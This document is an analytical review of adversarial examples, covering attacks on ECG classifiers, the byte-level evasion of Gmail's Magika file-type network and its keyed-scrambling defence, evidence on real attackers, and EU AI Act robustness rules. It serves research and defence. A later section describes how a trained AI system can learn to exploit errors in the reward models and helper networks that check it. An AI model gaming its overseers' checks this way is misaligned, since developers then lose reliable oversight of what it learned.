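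Finlayson and his co-authors note that some American providers already choose billing codes that raise their payments, so the motive exists even though the method is still hypothetical. A company testing a drug could be similarly tempted to alter images if a network used them to judge whether the drug had worked. In both cases a legitimate user of the system alters the file, so keeping outsiders away from the network would not help.

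Han and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, tested a convolutional network that looks for irregular heart rhythms in single-lead recordings, which wearable devices can make. Ordinary attacks work badly here because they add small square steps that no heart produces to the trace, so a doctor might notice them. This problem doesn't arise with photographs.

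The researchers therefore smoothed the change by averaging each value with its neighbours, and made this smoothing part of the search. Averaging removes changes that flip up and down at every point but barely affects slow ones, so the attack had to find slow changes that still fooled the network. It did so for 74 per cent of the recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. The restriction gave little protection against an attacker who had planned for it, as with blurring a digit before classifying it.

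Han and his co-authors used the network's weights and edited stored recordings. They tested a classifier, not a working monitor or a hospital's procedures. A doctor reading the trace would still see the original rhythm, so the danger is greatest where nobody checks the trace.

### Files that must still run

Altered malware must still run, so an attacker can't change just any byte. Changing an instruction may crash the program, and changing the header may stop the computer from opening the file. Researchers therefore change only the parts that a computer ignores, such as comments and some descriptive fields. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that gradients can also guide attacks on detectors that first turn a file into a list of measurements, if the attacker can build a real file with the required measurements.

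Limiting how much an attacker can change the input matters less for malware than for images. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that malware with 1,000 altered bytes is just as malicious as malware with ten, and not necessarily more conspicuous. They still count bytes, because a small number shows how fragile a network is and makes defences easier to compare.

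Researchers attacked Magika, a small convolutional network that Google published and used in Gmail. The original model is about one megabyte. It reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file and classifies the file as one of 113 types. Gmail used this classification to help choose a specialised malware scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misidentify a file's type can send the file to the wrong scanner, without having to fool the right one.

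The researchers had permission from Gmail, and the attack was white-box because Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published. When they allowed changes that could break the files, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90 per cent of them. They then tested seven common file types, including PDF, Word and JavaScript, using only changes that preserved the format. They could still fool the network every time, and in 90 per cent of cases they needed no more than 13 bytes, less than 1 per cent of the 1,536 that the network reads.

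They also tested the whole system once, by sending a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own, and it arrived. This proves that the attack was possible, but they had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they had to get past other checks besides Magika. The final file might also have been harder for some recipients to open. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies only to the network, and the success rate against Gmail as a whole is unknown.

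### Protecting the Gmail network

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that would work if Gmail kept its new weights secret. After they retrained the network from a different random start, transferred attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an attacker who had the weights. But attackers could recover most of the difference by training several networks of their own and fooling all of them at once. Changing which parts of the file the network reads also failed, because attackers who trained enough substitute networks again succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

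Adversarial training helped only against changes no larger than those used in training, and it made the network less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99 to 97 per cent when the researchers trained against changes of 10 bytes, and below 90 per cent when they trained against 15. A service that handles billions of messages would misroute many more files if accuracy fell by even two percentage points.

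The defence Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten rounds. More rounds would hide the patterns from the network as well as the attacker. With one round, an attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

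This follows Kerckhoffs's principle better than hiding the weights does, because an attacker who knows the method gains little without the key. But it protects only against transfer attacks. Nasr and his co-authors accept that someone who stole the key and weights, or who could send enough test files to the real system, would do better. They aimed to stop the network from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, a more modest goal than making it robust.

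### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out the successful attacks described above to learn whether they were possible. None was a crime, and Wang's and Nasr's teams reported their findings to the companies concerned. These attacks don't show whether criminals use the same methods.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation. They also carried out the phishing study mentioned earlier, in which most of the pages that the detector was unsure about were unlike anything in its training data. A small part of the rest contained the cropped, masked and blurred images, tricks that had been known for decades.

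A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might prefer such tricks. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Most research counts queries, which would make the slower team's attack look more efficient, but a criminal might accept 288 extra queries to save days of work.

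Real systems also make the query attacks described earlier harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts. The final decision draws on several layers and doesn't appear immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it.

Researchers have rarely studied how much money and effort such attacks take. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none measured the human effort.

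The lack of known cases is still only weak evidence that no one has used gradients. A successful evasion leaves a spam message or an infected computer, neither of which necessarily shows how the attacker found the change. The phishing study could also have missed gradient attacks because it examined only pages that the detector was unsure about. Such an attack can aim for a confident error, and the sample would not have included a page that the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

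Lists of "real-world" attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In some, academics attacked real products without malice, and it is often unclear who else would want to attack them. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, or ordinary security measures would have largely prevented it.

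One case in the catalogue did involve criminals, who stole money through a government tax system in China. They got past a face-recognition check with videos made from other people's photographs. This is a documented attack on a machine-learning system, but it is impersonation, not an adversarial example in the sense used here. Gupta and Passerone mention a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber test car that hit a pedestrian in Arizona, but these were accidents and don't count as attacks, because nobody was trying to fool either car.

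*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that watch a computer network for intruders, also says there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such systems. It argues that real attackers don't have the model's weights, can't query the system, and do better with simple changes that require no knowledge of it.

This argument is convincing for a detector hidden inside a company, but anyone could download the weights of Magika, the network Gmail was using to decide which scanner sees a file. Nasr and colleagues argue that fooling Magika was also easier than the usual alternative of disguising the malware so well that a specialised scanner misses it. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, they have had little reason to compute gradients so far, but a published network with Magika's role could give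 them a reason.

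## The argument from fooled networks to distrust

An attacker may be able to fool a network without making it dangerous to use. The danger also depends on who would want to fool it, what they can do, and what follows from a wrong answer. The argument for distrust therefore has five premises:

1. The network has adversarial examples.
2. Someone has a motive to use them.
3. That person can obtain enough knowledge of the network and enough control of its input.
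4. No defence or proof rules the attack out.
5. A wrong output leads to harm.

The conclusion is that nobody should trust the network in that role when its output leads straight to an action, with no person or other system checking it.

The premises establish that harm is possible, but not that it is likely or large. The conclusion also depends on the harm being serious enough to justify a second check. Even if one of the premises is false, a network may still make too many ordinary errors to be trusted.

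### Errors that every classifier has

The first premise is sometimes false. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, 2023) notes that a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by searching every line of play. The premise is almost always true of systems that recognise images or files, but one objection is that it is trivially true. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. By that definition every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, and so do people, since camouflage and disguises fool them.

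An attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. If a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, 100 ordinary inputs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one error. At 97 per cent accuracy, the chance is 95 per cent. Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file classifier by the same two percentage points, so a defence against altered inputs can make the test set attack more likely to succeed.

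Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues about how much such errors matter. He argues that for security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. FGSM's adversarial examples take up no volume in the space of possible images, but an attacker can compute one directly. This answers the objection fairly well. A spammer gains only when the filter misjudges his own message. People also make mistakes, but an attacker can copy a network and test a thousand inputs on it overnight, which he can't do with a human guard.

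### Motives and simpler means

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many attackers have a motive to use the adversarial examples that researchers usually study. In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that impose such limits, and sorted them by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
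|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that seems normal to people nearby | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
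| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Illegal streamers and malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small. People who watch an illegal stream will put up with a cropped picture, and a malware author can rewrite the whole program if it still does its job.

Many attackers also have an easier option. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid fines can coat the number plate with a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph, which would work even if people read the pictures. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* similarly argues that attackers are more likely to get into most machine-learning systems through insecure code than through a mathematical attack.

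This critique both strengthens and weakens the argument. Some simple methods still work by fooling the network, which makes the second premise easier to satisfy. Gilmer and colleagues tried two of them on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In one attack, they drew a line at a random angle across each digit. They typically needed only six queries to find a line that caused an error, and they didn't need to know the network's weights, design or training data. In the other, they changed only background pixels, which reduced robust accuracy to zero. Both attacks exceed the 0.3 limit, but people can still read the digits.

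Other simple methods, such as removing a stop sign, don't depend on the network's errors. A missing sign endangers human drivers too, so replacing the network with a person would not remove the danger. If attackers would choose such a method anyway, the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples adds little to the risk. That is a good reason to worry less about stickers on stop signs, but not about spam or malware, where the attacker's whole aim is to get past the filter.

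### Access

The third premise combines knowledge of the network with control of its input, and control is often harder to get. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore practical problems such as gaining access, changing light, noisy transmission and redundant sensors. The tests on four commercial cars, in which nearly every attack failed, support this objection.

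The objection that attacks are hard to carry out in practice is much weaker where the attacker writes the input. A malware filter receives a file exactly as the attacker made it, with no camera or weather to alter it. Keeping the network's weights secret helps somewhat, but an attacker can design the attack on a substitute network instead, and the random lines did not require one.

An attack's success also depends on how the owner responds to failed attempts. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a pornographic image. Even an attack that takes six queries is then usually useless, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

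### The demand for a proof

Read strictly, the fourth premise sets too high a standard for a defence. Companies employ security guards even though nobody can prove that a good disguise won't fool them. A fairer standard is that a defence should make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Most published defences have failed to meet that standard too.

The defence can also be outside the network. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and that the iPhone's face recognition uses a depth map as well as a picture. Such measures can work very well, but they don't refute the argument against relying on one network's answer to one input, because they avoid doing so.

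Whether a defence inside the network is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 3 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 27. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when attackers supply more than 3/(3 + 27), or 10 per cent, of the inputs. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 3/(3 + 270), or about 1 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the threshold for one real defence was 7.1 per cent. Spam filters may well face that many attacks, but a clinic's image classifier probably doesn't.

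### Errors that people catch

A wrong output does no harm if someone corrects it in time. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a number plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person may review the photograph, and whoever gets the fine by mistake can challenge it, so the trick mainly draws attention to the plate. Likewise, if an attacker alters a cheque so that a network reads too large an amount, the bank can reverse the payment once a teller looks at the image.

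In both cases the network isn't working alone, so the examples don't count against the conclusion. But they show that harm depends on the procedure around the network, which can change even if the network doesn't. A bank pleased with its network's accuracy may stop having tellers look at cheques, which would make the fifth premise true.

### An aircraft controller and a malware filter

The argument leads to different conclusions about two of the uses discussed earlier. One is a closed aircraft controller, similar to the ACAS Xu prototypes, that takes its inputs from the aircraft's own sensors. The other is a malware filter that anyone can send files to and that relies, as Gmail's did, on a network with published weights.

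| Premise | Closed aircraft controller | Open malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial examples | Found near some inputs, proved absent near others | Found for nearly every file, usually within 13 bytes |
| 2. Motive | Possible but rare | Common, because malware makes money |
| 3. Knowledge and control | Difficult, because the attacker must change what the sensors measure | Easy, because the weights are public and the attacker writes the file |
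| 4. No defence or proof | Partly false, because a verifier can check whole regions of inputs | True for an attacker with full access |
| 5. Harm | Possibly a collision | An infected computer, if nothing else stops the file |

The argument is stronger against the filter than against the aircraft controller, mainly because of the third premise, even though the worst outcome is far worse for the aircraft. The controller receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. To change them, an attacker would have to tamper with the sensors or fly another aircraft into the right position. Anyone prepared to fly an aircraft at another one is dangerous whether or not the network makes a mistake, so here too the attacker has a simpler method than fooling the network.

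They also differ on the fourth premise. When a network has only five inputs, people can describe a region of situations and state the right advice for all of it. Files have no comparable limit, so a proof that covers every change of up to 13 bytes would not rule out an attack that changes 14.

A designer should still want a second safeguard alongside the controller, mainly because of ordinary errors. Reluplex found a fault in one of the prototypes without any attacker being involved. Attacks would be a stronger reason for distrust if the controller took the other aircraft's position from a radio message that anyone could send, because an attacker could then set some of the network's inputs directly.

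The filter is still worth having because it saves work, even though some attackers get past it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often use such detectors while assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them. A detector can, for example, stop known malware from unsophisticated attackers or send suspicious files to the right experts.

### What small networks suggest about more capable ones

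OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post whose authors include Goodfellow and Papernot, describes adversarial examples as evidence that even simple algorithms can behave in ways their designers didn't intend. The post connects them to AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against people's intentions. Work in that field usually concerns systems much more intelligent than people, and the post recommends adversarial examples as a concrete problem that researchers can already study. A linear classifier with 784 weights is enough to establish the claim about simple algorithms, but it doesn't show whether more capable systems will share the weakness.

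Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, argues that the weakness matters even if nobody expects an attack. A network that seems to recognise birds may have learned a set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. The test score doesn't reveal this, because the test images resemble the training images. Davis worries most about a network that judges whether an action is good, when another system uses its judgement to guide a search.

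Suppose such a network wrongly approves one bad action in 1,000. It will almost always refuse a system that proposes a single bad action, but a system that tries 10,000 of them will almost certainly find one that the network approves.

Gleave and McLean apply this idea to the way developers train AI systems. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers use helper networks to train or check a main system. A reward model, for example, learns from people's ratings to score answers, and training then adjusts the main system to earn high scores.
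2. The helpers have errors that an attacker could exploit, as nearly all machine-learning systems do.
3. Training that rewards high scores also rewards any output that exploits those errors.
4. The main system may therefore learn to satisfy the helper without doing what people wanted.

Here the main system takes the attacker's place, and it needs no malice or intelligence. Gradient descent can find a helper's errors much as PGD finds those of a digit network.

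The third step applies more to some methods than to others. Gleave and McLean rate the risk as high when the helper's score is the training signal. They rate it lower when the main system learns by imitating people, because it then gains nothing from fooling a helper. A tool that only inspects the finished system is also safer. But if developers adjust the training and try again after a failed inspection, the main system gets several chances to pass by exploiting an error.

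The argument would matter less if systems lost this weakness as they became more capable. Gleave and McLean think they might not, and their main evidence comes from the board game Go. Their team trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any person. KataGo is already strongly superhuman when it searches about 2,000 positions per move, but the opponent still won 76 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million.

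This is good evidence that excellent average performance doesn't guarantee robustness, especially since a Go program is meant to withstand opponents. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of system. The opponent also won only about 3 per cent of games against two similar programs, although a member of the team learned its strategy and then often beat one of them himself.

In 2023, Gleave and McLean estimated a 20 per cent chance that the problem will be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45 per cent chance that it will be solved later, and a 35 per cent chance that it will never be solved. Their standard for a solution is only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They describe the figures as subjective, and there is no obvious way to test them.

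### Whether the weakness can be fixed

In the title of a post listed on LessWrong's *Adversarial Examples (AI)* page, Stanislav Fort calls solving the image problem "a baby version of general AI alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In both problems, a trained function has to agree with human judgement on inputs that no human has labelled. The image problem should be easier, because people can usually tell what a picture shows, so a decade of limited progress on it is discouraging.

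A solution for images might not work for other systems, however. A reader commenting on Davis's post points out that adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each altered input. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered image of a dog still shows a dog, but they have neither the list nor the answers for a system that might take any action.

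Davis is cautiously hopeful. He recounts a 2018 exchange between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI safety. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. Yudkowsky expected that a powerful intelligence could still find errors, and that more computing power alone wouldn't remove them.

Davis leans towards Christiano because of an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. They attacked adversarially trained image networks with changes of up to 30 in ℓ₂ distance (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130). The altered images also changed what people saw, at least when they looked for no more than 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. People therefore share some of these networks' remaining errors.

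The CIFAR-10 results partly fit Christiano's guess, since larger networks and more data raised robust accuracy. But the estimated computation needed to reach human performance with current methods is so large that Yudkowsky's doubt about computing power also looks reasonable.

Gleave and McLean offer the history of cryptography as a reason for hope. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades, but AES, a standard since 2001, has withstood intense study. The comparison is encouraging only if a similar defense exists for neural networks, one that may be hard to find but is very hard to break once found.

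### Failure under attack and in ordinary use

A sceptic can reply that adversarial examples reveal little about ordinary reliability. Random changes to the input hardly affect even a network that is fooled every time by deliberate changes, so a user whose network no one is attacking might never encounter an adversarial example. On this view, failing under attack doesn't make a network unreliable in ordinary use, just as a bridge isn't unsafe for traffic because it would collapse if someone removed the right bolts.

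Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer evidence that errors under attack and errors on noisy images have the same underlying cause. For example, suppose a linear classifier misreads an image 1 per cent of the time when bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each of its 784 pixels. The classifier's boundary must then be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 2.8, so an attacker needs a change only one twelfth as long, and errors on noisy images are therefore a sign that adversarial examples lie nearby.

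The same calculation supports part of the sceptic's reply. If the classifier misreads only one noisy copy in a million, the boundary is still 0.48 away, about a sixth of the length of the noise. An attacker will easily find that boundary, even though an ordinary user's inputs will almost never cross it. Davis describes a more extreme case, in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet the spheres still contained points it would misclassify.

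The sceptic is therefore right about a small network that nobody attacks, where tests on realistic inputs, including noisy ones, are the better guide. But the sceptic's reply fails wherever something searches for errors. Gleave and McLean argue that training a main system against a helper is such a search, so ordinary use of the helper is also an attack on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law covers both kinds of failure. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses. Providers must include,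 "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but not a proof or a minimum robust accuracy. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and want their analysis to inform the standards. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may pose a difficulty, because it fits a stranger better than a clinic that alters its own images to deceive an insurer. The later passage on adversarial examples has no such limit, so it may cover the clinic.

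Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics and critical infrastructure.
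- 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, and for their safety components.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page shows both dates above the article, whose opening requirement is unchanged. The dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so they don't depend on when the standards are ready. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

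The article probably won't apply directly to either of the two networks compared above. Civil aviation has its own rules. Under the amended text in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, new rules on AI safety components in aviation must take the high-risk requirements "into account". An email filter doesn't clearly belong to any of the Annex III areas that Legal 500 names, although the argument for distrust is stronger against the filter than against the aircraft controller.
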